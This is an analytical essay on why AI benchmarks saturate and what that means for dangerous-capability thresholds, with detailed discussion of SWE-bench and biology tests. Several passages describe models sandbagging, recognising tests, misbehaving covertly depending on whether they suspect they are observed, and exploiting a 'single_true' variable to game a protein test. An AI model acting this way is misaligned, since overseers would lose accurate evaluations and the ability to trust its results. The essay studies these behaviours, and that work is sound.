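Scores may bunch near the ceiling because the models have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues regard such saturation as a sign of progress. A developer can test for mastery by writing new items of the same kind and difficulty. A model that scores 97% on the old items and 96% on the new ones has probably learned the skill, but if it scores only 80% on the new ones, something other than mastery has raised its old score.

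One possible cause is contamination, where test material gets into the model's training data. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists exact copies of test items, paraphrases, the documents that items come from, and later discussions of the benchmark, all of which can raise scores. Searching the training data for passages that match test items will miss paraphrases. Outsiders usually cannot run such a search because most developers do not publish their data.

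Outsiders therefore look for signs of memorisation in a model's behaviour. They can compare the probability a model assigns to a benchmark's items in their published order with the probability it assigns to them in shuffled orders. If the model consistently assigns a higher probability to the published order, it was almost certainly trained on the benchmark file. This method doesn't detect training on paraphrased items or on items that appeared separately.

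Researchers can also hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. The question doesn't determine the exact wording of a wrong option, so a match suggests that the model remembers it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three succeeded much less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some of the new options, perhaps because these followed a pattern, so a single match does not prove contamination.

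*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined six models on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark covering dozens of school and university subjects. Five could recall the wording of questions and answer options exactly or almost exactly, and their accuracy changed when the researchers reworded the items. In science and technology subjects, tests of the models' behaviour found about 38 percentage points more memorisation than web searches had indicated. The study concludes that a substantial part of performance on MMLU comes from recognising the material, but it remains unclear how much of its score a particular model would keep on new questions.

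Scores can also become inflated without any leak, because developers keep using the same test to make choices. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 90%, and runs them on a benchmark of 400 items. Chance alone moves each score by about 1.5 points. If these chance variations are independent, the top score will average nearly 93%, although the version that earned it is no better than the others. The developer keeps that version, publishes its score and starts the next round from it.

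Choices that suit a benchmark's format may also bring real improvements that do not carry over to other work. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that years of such optimisation explain why older benchmarks are more saturated, though their study does not identify the mechanism. If they are right, this would also help explain why keeping a test private does not fully protect it, since a developer can still tune a model to the test using the model's scores or public material of the same type.

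Schmon concludes in *Measuring the Ruler* that the same score can mean different things for different models. A coding score of 95% is better evidence of programming skill if the developer never used the test than if it tuned the model on that test for a year. Schmon therefore treats saturation as evidence about whether a benchmark still measures the intended ability, not only as a sign that researchers need a harder benchmark.

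### Faulty items and SWE-bench

Faulty items often lower scores, whereas contamination and optimisation raise them. Faulty items also determine where the ceiling is, and they account for a larger share of a model's failures as the model improves. On the chemistry test described earlier, which has 400 questions and 20 errors in the answer key, a model that scores 50% fails 200 questions, only 20 of them because of the key. A model that scores 90% fails 40, half of them because of the key. Near the ceiling, the items that look hardest are therefore often faulty. In the *MMGist* study, all 12 models failed 695 items, and when the researchers checked these by hand, they found that 27.8% were defective.

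SWE-bench is a benchmark of real programming problems collected in 2023 from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the unrepaired code, and hidden tests check whether its repair works without breaking anything else. Because some of these tests rejected correct repairs, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three reviewing each one, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

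Over the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out why, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these problems, or about 82, had faults that made them extremely hard or impossible to solve.

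In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One of these problems was to make a diagram tool read the type labels in Python code. The hidden tests required a function named "get_annotation", which was not in the description, so a solution that worked but used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. One description covered a single mathematical bug, but the original programmer had fixed three at once, and the tests checked all three.

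OpenAI picked problems that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500. If models could not solve any of them without prior knowledge, the highest possible score would be at most 83.6%. The best score of 80.9% would then leave less than three points for improvement, rather than 19.

Prior knowledge can take a model past such a ceiling. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the setting had been added to the software in about version 4.1, which evidently came from prior knowledge of the project's later history.

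OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out what they remembered. All three reproduced details of some problems or repairs that they could hardly have guessed. Gemini reproduced details of one problem's description and repair when given only the problem's identification number. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't show how many points that added to their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

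The post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* criticised the new benchmark a day after OpenAI recommended it. OpenAI later audited the benchmark itself, because frontier models' scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The company estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. After the withdrawal, a commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* who had checked the entire set judged 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space where the hidden test required two.

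The best model scored 80.3%, which means it passed about 587 tasks. Only 531 tasks are sound by the lower count of faults, and 482 by the higher one. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, and perhaps more than 100, so the 30% of tasks with faults cannot all be impossible.

Overly lenient tests are part of the explanation. The engineers gave leniency as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, which a model can pass with an incomplete repair. Excluding these tasks lowers the engineers' total from 34.1% to 24.7%, close to the upper end of the independent estimate. For other tasks, a model may have guessed or remembered the missing requirement. OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, though less than in the older benchmark.

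A benchmark can overstate and understate a model's ability at the same time, and a plausible total score does not rule this out. OpenAI uses coding results partly to make decisions under its Preparedness Framework. A model that has memorized old repairs or passes because of lenient tests will seem closer to a capability threshold than it is, but it will seem further away if strict tests reject its correct work.

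## Why a cut-off score fails when its test saturates

To judge whether a model is dangerous, a developer has to infer from its benchmark score what people could do with it in the real world, even if the benchmark has no faulty items. That inference is much more reliable when the score is low than when it is high.

### Ruling out and confirming

Most tests of dangerous abilities are easier than causing the harm they stand for, which is why companies could treat a low score as evidence of safety, but a high score doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a 2024 essay, calls this a "weird one-directionality". For example, a model that finds the mistake in a written laboratory procedure may still be no use as a coach to an amateur, who may not know what to ask or may lack the manual skill to follow the advice.

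The essay takes its examples from the biology tests of that time. The UK AI Safety Institute found that models answered difficult biology questions as well as doctoral students who had an hour per question and could look up anything online. That hardly justified halting a release, since making a weapon takes much more than knowledge. FutureHouse, an AI-for-science startup, then asked models to work out why laboratory procedures had gone wrong, and they did far worse than PhD researchers. This poor result was more useful for a release decision than the good one, because a model that cannot troubleshoot is little help in coaching someone through lab work.

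*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI systems, calls this kind of reasoning an inability argument and lists its requirements. Expert attackers must identify ways the model could cause a catastrophe, then design "proxy tasks" that any model capable of causing one in those ways could also do. The model must fail these tasks even after extra training on them, and the developer needs reason to think that the training would have revealed the ability if the model had it. The model must also remain incapable while it is in use. Once the proxy tasks saturate, the model no longer fails them, so the argument no longer holds, even if the model is harmless.

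### The arithmetic of a saturated test

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, meaning that it has crossed the capability threshold. The model takes a test and passes if it reaches the cut-off score. While the test has headroom, dangerous models pass 95% of the time and harmless ones 10% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model is dangerous:

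- After a fail: (0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.90) ≈ 1.4%
- After a pass: (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10) ≈ 70%

A model that fails the test is almost certainly harmless. Passing is a serious warning, although about three in ten of the models that pass are harmless too.

Later models know more and reason better, whether or not they are dangerous, so harmless ones start to pass too. Suppose the pass rates rise to 99% for dangerous models and 90% for harmless ones:

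- After a pass: (0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.90) ≈ 22%

The developer started at 20% and has learned almost nothing. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 models, 200 of them dangerous.

| State of the test | Result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headroom | Fail | 10 | 720 | 1.4% |
| Headroom | Pass | 190 | 80 | 70% |
| Saturated | Fail | 2 | 80 | 2.4% |
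| Saturated | Pass | 198 | 720 | 22% |

A fail on the saturated test would still be reassuring, but only 82 models in 1,000 now fail, compared with 730 before. The developer can still use the test to clear a weak model, but is worried about stronger ones.

The strength of a pass as evidence of danger depends on how much more often dangerous models pass the test than harmless ones. Before the test saturates, a pass multiplies the odds of danger by 9.5 (95% divided by 10%), but afterward by only 1.1. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about attacks on a model's safeguards. If an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt is better evidence of safety than five failed attempts with an attack that works on 90% and 85%. If the two rates are equal, the results provide no evidence, however many times testers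 repeat the attack.

Adding more saturated tests doesn't help much. If ten independent tests each multiplied the odds of danger by 1.1, passing all ten would raise its probability from 20% to 39%, which still would not settle whether the model is dangerous. In practice the tests are not independent. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that benchmark scores are highly correlated even across different subjects, so the tenth pass mostly repeats information from the first.

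Saturation also makes disagreements harder to resolve. An optimist might put the initial chance of danger at 5% and a pessimist at 50%. If the model fails the test with headroom, their estimates fall to about 0.3% and 5%, and both might agree to release it. If it passes the saturated test, their estimates barely change, to about 5% and 52%, so the decision depends on whose initial estimate is used.

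### What a rule can do next

A developer whose test has saturated can treat the threshold as crossed, treat it as not crossed, replace the test, or leave the decision to someone's judgement.

Treating the threshold as crossed means putting safeguards on all 918 models that pass, including 720 that don't need them. Biologists and security researchers get more refusals, and the developer pays for monitoring and security. The developer safeguards about 4.6 models for each dangerous one, so the precaution is worthwhile if the harm prevented by safeguarding one dangerous model outweighs the burden of safeguarding about 4.6 models. Where the harm could be thousands of deaths, the expected benefit can outweigh that burden even if the safeguards often fail. This is a good argument for filters and access limits, and Anthropic applied safeguards on similar grounds when its biology results became ambiguous.

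A high score on an easy test is a weaker argument for pausing development than for adding safeguards, because a pause costs far more. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* predicts that many decision-makers will find results from easy tests too weak to justify such measures. A developer that has to protect every model has a reason to make its safeguards cheap and precise. It also has less reason to keep testing, since no realistic result would change what it must do, and it might then fail to notice when a model crosses the next, more serious threshold.

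If the developer treats the threshold as not crossed until someone proves otherwise, it avoids all the needless safeguards but releases 198 dangerous models without protection. The developer keeps the savings, while most of the harm would fall on outsiders. Because it benefits from the lack of proof, the developer also has no commercial reason to pay for a test that might show the threshold has been crossed. Competition makes this worse, since a company that finds a danger and acts on it may lose customers to a competitor that didn't test for it.

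Replacing the test keeps the rule intact, and it is the natural choice if a better test is ready. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a simple model of what happens when no better test is ready. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and assume that the tests at each level have a sensitivity, *r*. If an AI model has moved a distance *d* past a threshold and the tests over that stretch are equally sensitive, the probability that they missed the crossing is exp(−*r* × *d*). With a sensitivity of 2, the tests miss a model one unit past the threshold about 14% of the time. With a sensitivity of 0.5, they miss it 61% of the time, and the miss rate falls to 14% only when the model is four units past. If there are no tests beyond the threshold, the crossing is never detected. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend spending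 on tests for much more severe dangers as well as for those just beyond current models.

A harder test can miss more dangerous models. If it is so hard that dangerous models pass only 70% of the time, and harmless ones 10%, a model that fails has a 7.7% chance of being dangerous instead of 1.4%. To rule an ability out, a test has to be easy for dangerous models but too hard for harmless ones, and the range of difficulty that meets both conditions narrows as harmless models improve.

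The essay on harder tests suggests working backwards from a test that would convince people a model is dangerous if the model passed it. Its example is a randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Each would get $50,000, a basic laboratory and perhaps three months. Half would have an AI mentor, and the others would have only the internet. If only the AI group succeeded, that would be strong evidence of danger. But such a trial is slow, and the developer has to decide what to do with the model in the meantime. A developer that chooses the new test after seeing its model's results on the old one may also be tempted to pick one that the model will fail. Agreeing on the replacement and its cut-off in advance would reduce that temptation.

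Human judgement can take in evidence that no score captures, such as how a model went about a task. But its error rate is unknown, and the people judging often work for the company that wants to release the model. Even well-informed people can read the same threshold differently. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that roughly doubles the pace of overall progress in AI capabilities. In early November 2026, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that it apparently already had. Cotra works at METR and based this conclusion on Anthropic's policy and on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check who is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A company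 that relies on human judgement has an incentive to choose sympathetic judges and to limit the evidence they can see or publish.

### Why a low score may not reassure

In the example, failing a test with headroom seemed to show that a model was not dangerous, but only because we assumed that dangerous models pass 95% of the time. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, reject that assumption. They argue that tests can show that a model has an ability but never that it lacks one. This seems to reverse the claim that failing is informative and passing is not.

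A model that passes the test has shown that it can do the test tasks, but those tasks may be much easier than causing harm, so a high score leaves it unclear whether the model is dangerous. A model that really cannot do the tasks could hardly cause harm, but a low score does not establish that it cannot do them, because it might have succeeded under better conditions.

Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and it can greatly raise the model's score. In Barnett and Thiergart's main example, GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one type in a hacking benchmark. With better software around it, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them in several attempts. The FutureHouse result on laboratory procedures has a related weakness, because the human experts could use tools and the models could not.

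If poor elicitation reduces the share of dangerous models that pass to 60%, while 10% of harmless models still pass, a model that fails has a 10% chance of being dangerous. That is seven times the original 1.4%, and no one could detect the difference from the score.

Newer work has the same difficulty. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compared three sets of supporting software on five models, notes that published scores mix what a model can do with what its software allows. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models more computing power and let them resubmit their answers, but still treats its results as a lower bound because more elaborate methods might raise the scores. A developer may also fail to test the most capable version of its model. Only OpenAI has promised to test versions specially trained for a dangerous task, according to *AI companies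 should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, and there is little evidence that it has kept the promise.

Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion seems too strong for misuse, as they partly concede. To assess misuse, a developer only needs to know what an attacker could get the model to do, not everything it could do. If the testers have a version without refusals, can train it further and know more than the likely attackers, their failure is good evidence that attackers would fail too. This advantage disappears if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, because attackers can then do everything the testers did and have more time. It also doesn't help with a model that acts on its own against the developer's wishes, since such a model might use abilities that no tester brought out.

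A model might also sandbag, or underperform on purpose. Extra training can counter this for known tasks, but Barnett and Thiergart note that it needs examples of success, which nobody has for attacks that humans have not yet invented. Bad elicitation software holds back harmless and dangerous models alike, but only a model that has an ability can hide it, so sandbagging makes low scores least reliable for the most capable models.

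To sandbag selectively, a model has to notice that it is being tested. To measure how well models can do this, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

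These figures show that models can recognise tests when asked, but not how often they think about it unprompted or that they lower their scores as a result. There is more direct evidence about behaviour than about ability. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, in which a model misbehaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they added the thought that it was in a test. Recognising a benchmark can raise or lower a model's ability score, because the model may also look up the answers.

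### Running out of upper bounds

To rule out an ability, a developer needs an upper bound on what the model can do. Early in 2026, a researcher argued that evaluators were running out of benchmarks that could provide one. Harder tests had restored some headroom in 2025 after older ones saturated, but within about a year the best models had mastered many of the harder ones too. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human 12 hours, but the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks available. Anthropic's own tests had also reached their limits, so it surveyed its staff about the model's research ability.

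The researcher also argued that new tests will not keep up, because each generation costs more and takes longer to build. Measuring how long people need for 50 tasks of 32 hours each, with two people per task, would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could cost over a million dollars. Models might master the tasks before the test is finished. The researcher therefore forecast that, if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier would be enough to rule out dangerous capabilities in frontier models. Uplift studies, which compare people with and without an AI model, take months. Outsiders may distrust a company's survey of its own employees, and arrangements for independent assessors were still at an early stage.

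One reply is that saturated tests contain more information than their scores. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this on past models. The researchers took the items that the three best earlier models had all solved and kept only the correct answers of newer models, so the scores were identical. An AI judge then compared the full records of how pairs of models reached those answers, and the researchers used the comparisons to predict how the newer models would do on harder items. Across 16 models, the prediction error was about a fifth of the error from using scores alone.

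This result is impressive, but it does not yet provide an upper bound. When the researchers also tested earlier periods, the method did no better than scores alone in four of ten cases in mathematics and science. It also underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Underestimates are the most serious error for a rule meant to catch dangerous models, and they are most likely with a new kind of model. Hiding the models' reasoning made the predictions three to four times worse in coding, cybersecurity and science, and outsiders often can't see the full reasoning of commercial models. Even a perfect prediction would only rank a model against others, without showing how much ability the harm requires.

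Another reply is that evaluators can find cheaper measures. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* lists several, such as having AI models estimate how long a task would take people, or observing how people use AI in real work. These might show whether AI makes researchers ten times faster without establishing whether a model can handle tasks that would take people more than 200 hours. That may be enough for a rule about AI research, because research speed is closer than task length to what the rule is about.

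A benchmark can be very informative about progress and still be unable to rule anything out. Some researchers don't accept that benchmarks are in decline, and one participant in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* calls the present almost a "golden age of benchmarking", because more capable models give benchmarks more to measure. That may be true of comparisons between models. Epoch AI also acknowledges that testing before release cannot put an upper limit on what a model may do later if it learns from repeated attempts. In Epoch AI's own test of this, models play a long board game repeatedly and have so far improved little if at all.

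By late 2026, the evidence on the forecast was mixed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, agree that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. But the same METR update includes tasks that models still fail, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported. METR's staff considered none of the new tests that models designed for AI systems useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures are evidence against models being able to replace AI researchers entirely, but they provide little evidence about biology or hacking. The test-design task also depends on expert graders, so it already relies partly on judgement.

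Seeking an upper bound on a model's ability makes sense only while the model is below the threshold, and if AI keeps improving, an accurate test will eventually show that it is not. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer in early 2025 that inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, would fail within a year. In cybersecurity, they lasted somewhat longer for OpenAI's models, until the company announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached its Critical level. A harder hacking test could not have shown that Astra was below that level. As *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) anticipated, a developer in this position has to argue instead that the ability will not lead to unacceptable harm, so it has to test its safeguards.

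## Biological risk: applying safeguards when danger cannot be ruled out

Biology was the first area in which AI companies ran out of tests that could show their models were below the capability threshold. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each responded by treating a model as if it had crossed the threshold, although neither company had established that it had. Each released its model with safeguards against weapons misuse.

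### How the quick tests stopped clearing models

Most early biology tests consisted of written questions because a developer can put these to a new model within hours. One set, from the benchmark LAB-Bench, covers how to fix a faulty laboratory procedure. LAB-Bench came out in July 2024, and Transformer reported that OpenAI's o1-preview had nearly caught up with human experts by that September.

OpenAI regained some room to measure improvement by rewriting 108 of the questions so that the model has to write its own answer instead of choosing from a list. It also had 19 PhD scientists with laboratory experience answer them. The cut-off is 54%, the 80th percentile of the scientists' scores. GPT-6 Astra, released two years after o1-preview, scored only 41%.

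Two other tests that OpenAI uses for its High level have not remained as useful. The table shows OpenAI's reported results for GPT-6 Astra from September 2026.

| Test | Questions | Cut-off, from experts' scores | Astra | Astra with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
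| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The tacit-knowledge test covers things that people usually learn only by working in the field. TroubleshootingBench uses procedures that scientists had followed in their own laboratories and that are not available online. OpenAI thinks the tacit-knowledge test may be saturated and TroubleshootingBench may be getting close. It is considering retiring both, so keeping the material private has not preserved them. A score of 48%, or even 63%, seems low for a test that is nearly saturated. Either the highest score achievable in practice is far below 100%, or OpenAI means that TroubleshootingBench is no longer useful because models already outscore the experts.

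The last column counts refusals as correct because a model that refuses a question may have been able to answer it. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra's plain score is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60 and its adjusted score to 54, so it refused 16 questions. Excluding those questions, as SecureBio does in its own tests, would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Astra is therefore below the 80% cut-off on the plain score and above it with either adjustment. OpenAI's adjustment is more cautious, but it gives only an upper bound, since a model that refused every question would score 100%.

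A test can also stop being useful for ruling out danger long before it saturates. The expert baseline on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is 21.6%, and SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%. Scores can still rise enough for the test to be useful in comparing models, but a developer cannot use a score this high to argue that its model has less virology knowledge than an expert.

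### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic reached this point in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 covers much more than quizzes. The company ran trials to measure how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, and had experts probe it for dangerous help. It also used long virology tasks, LAB-Bench and a test of whether the model could get around the checks on DNA orders. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 gave enough help to require ASL-3 safeguards, but it concluded from this evidence that it could not rule this out.

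Anthropic's policy at the time was to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold if the company could not show that the model was sufficiently far below it. The burden of proof was therefore on the developer, as it is under the non-inferiority rule for regressions. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 at the same time under the older ASL-2 safeguards, because it could still show that this weaker model was far enough below the threshold.

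For users, the main change was a set of classifiers that block material that could help with weapons. The ASL-3 deployment rules mainly concern chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with fairly modest resources and expertise, so most users would never encounter the classifiers, though a virologist might. Anthropic also had to protect the model's weights better against theft.

OpenAI made a similar decision that July for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It was the first release OpenAI treated as High in biology. OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking a precautionary approach.

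Anthropic can apply its "ASL-3" label without claiming anything about the model, because the label refers to a set of protections. OpenAI's "High" is a level of ability, so anyone who sees only the rating will think OpenAI found that ability, even when it applied the rating as a precaution. OpenAI's wording has since become firmer. It stated that the biology results for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a 2026 model specialised in the life sciences, met the threshold for High but not for Critical.

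### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, after applying thresholds for more than two years, Anthropic said they were much less clear than it had expected. Some models had plainly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. It called this a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, for example, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high.

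Anthropic had looked for better evidence, including by supporting a large trial in a working laboratory (a "wet lab"). The results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. For example, if a trial takes nine months from the choice of model to the final analysis, and the developer releases a new model every three months, its results will be for a model three generations old.

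This delay weakens reassuring results much more than alarming ones. If novices succeed with the old model's help, they will almost certainly succeed with the new one's, and the developer can act on the finding at once. If they fail, the new model might still be good enough to help them succeed, so a slow trial can hardly rule out danger.

The ambiguity also made the policy less useful for influencing others. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made a weak case. Uncertainty can be enough for a company to put filters on its own product, but it gives competitors little reason to take on the same burden.

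### What the uplift studies found

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two uplift studies with different results. In one, non-experts tried to write a feasible protocol for a virology procedure. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of success of those with only the internet. In the other, 153 participants did practical laboratory work with several stages, some using AI models from mid-2025. The trial found no significant effect of AI on whether participants completed all the stages.

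An odds ratio of 4.7 compares odds, so it does not mean that people succeeded 4.7 times as often. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, the same ratio would give about 34% in the AI group. If 50% had, it would give about 82%. Both effects are large, but they apply only to writing a protocol.

The laboratory trial comes closer to the capability threshold, but it was too small for its null result to rule out a moderate effect. Suppose the participants were split evenly, one in ten people without AI would finish, and AI doubled that to one in five. A trial of this size would fail to find a significant difference about 59% of the time. It would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the completion rate to about 28%. The trial is therefore evidence against a dramatic effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but a smaller effect that would worry a biosecurity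 official remains possible.

The two results are compatible, because models may help a great deal with planning while most beginners still fail at the hands-on work. If so, quick written tests measure the part of the task where AI has advanced most, and they will overstate the danger as long as laboratory skill remains the bottleneck. The tests would become much more relevant if models learned to coach people through the practical work or to run laboratory equipment themselves.

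Both studies measure what AI adds to other tools, which CSIS considers the right thing to measure in any test of dangerous capabilities. The result depends on which tools are chosen for comparison. Suppose one model makes a novice 1.2 times as likely to succeed as without AI, and each of its four successors raises that likelihood by the same factor. Each model would look nearly harmless compared with what came before it, but the fifth would make success about 2.5 times as likely as without AI.

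OpenAI's framework avoids this by comparing its models with the tools of 2021. A fixed baseline is harder to test against, because a control group today would have to avoid the AI answers that search engines now provide. It may also overstate how much a particular release changes, since withholding one more model achieves little if several competitors already offer the same help. But every developer can make that argument about the others, so a baseline that moves with the market could let the whole industry pass a threshold without any company having to act.

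### The biology results for GPT-6.2

OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models High in biology and chemistry in November 2026. Its system card reports the tests for High separately from those for Critical. Mowshowitz noted a slight decline on the tests for High and a small net gain on those for Critical.

The four tests for Critical are not yet saturated. Two months earlier, GPT-6 Astra had missed the cut-off on all of them. In each test, the model must predict the outcome of laboratory work. Three use unpublished data, so the model cannot have memorised those results.

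| What the model predicts | Cut-off | GPT-6 Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Which variants of a gene-therapy vector will assemble properly | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations affect the function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| The results of an academic cell-entry experiment | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear next in viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra came closest to the cut-off on the first task, covering about three quarters of the distance from a simple baseline's score of 0.288. It did no better there than the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529. On the protein task, Astra scored 0.40, compared with Sol's 0.30.

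The cut-offs are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. OpenAI finds them difficult to set and expects to change its methods and thresholds. For the three newer tests, it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The tasks are also deliberately harmless stand-ins, and nobody has shown that a model with the dangerous ability would do well on them.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several less formal assessments that OpenAI added for GPT-6.2. In one, the research firm Sequitur had the model plan and run several weeks of simulated laboratory work with harmless organisms and no guidance after the start. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying. In another, two experts in pandemic science questioned a version of the model without biological safeguards to see whether it would come up with new threats. They concluded that it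 "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into anything creative or novel.

This verdict is only partly reassuring, because the experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge who is looking for ideas, whereas the Critical level concerns what a real expert could do with the model. An expert would bring ideas and use the model to develop them. Specialised models may matter too. CSIS describes researchers who used AI models of genomes to design viruses that kill bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 worked. The project needed expert staff and extensive laboratory screening, so it provides little evidence about what novices could do, but it suggests that tests of a general-purpose model alone could miss what a well-equipped laboratory can do with several kinds of AI.

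SecureBio's independent assessment supports OpenAI's rating. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no clear increase in biological capability. GPT-6.2 Astra did modestly better on a test about human pathogens but worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. A variant without safeguards was asked to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and it reached 78% to 107% of the published performance, depending on the tool. Mowshowitz doubts that the models belong at Critical, but he is not confident of this.

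### Do the tests measure the danger?

Outsiders have trouble judging this because companies have often published too little about their tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM reporting criteria and recommended more transparency where reporting was limited.

More detail does help, as when OpenAI explained why it was retiring two earlier tests for Critical. Readers could not have learned the reasons from the scores. In one test, the model had to identify which designed proteins really bind to a target, without being told that each set of five contained exactly one. Some unfinished versions of the model worked this out from a software variable whose name included "single_true". The other test used a second AI model's predictions to score DNA designs, so the tested model could have done well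 by learning the second model's mistakes.

Laboratory experiments are the obvious remedy, and developers have run some on harmless material. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to have GPT-5 improve a standard cloning procedure over several rounds of lab work. Such a project shows whether a model's advice works in the lab, but not whether a novice could follow it, which is what the High threshold is about. It also takes far longer than a quiz.

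Weak tests are a reason for precaution as long as the safeguards impose little burden. Critics make a stronger case when they object that a precaution adopted on poor evidence is hard to withdraw, since the same tests are also too weak to justify removing it.

### What precaution costs legitimate users

The burden of wrongly refused requests falls mainly on biologists. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology requests and answered 99% of safe ones. In SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra, the safeguarded version refused 83% of high-risk requests but answered only 95% of safe ones. OpenAI's own figures for Astra show the same trade-off on a smaller scale. The share of harmless requests wrongly refused rose from 1.1% to 2.2%, while unsafe answers to the most severe requests fell from 5.7% to 0.2%.

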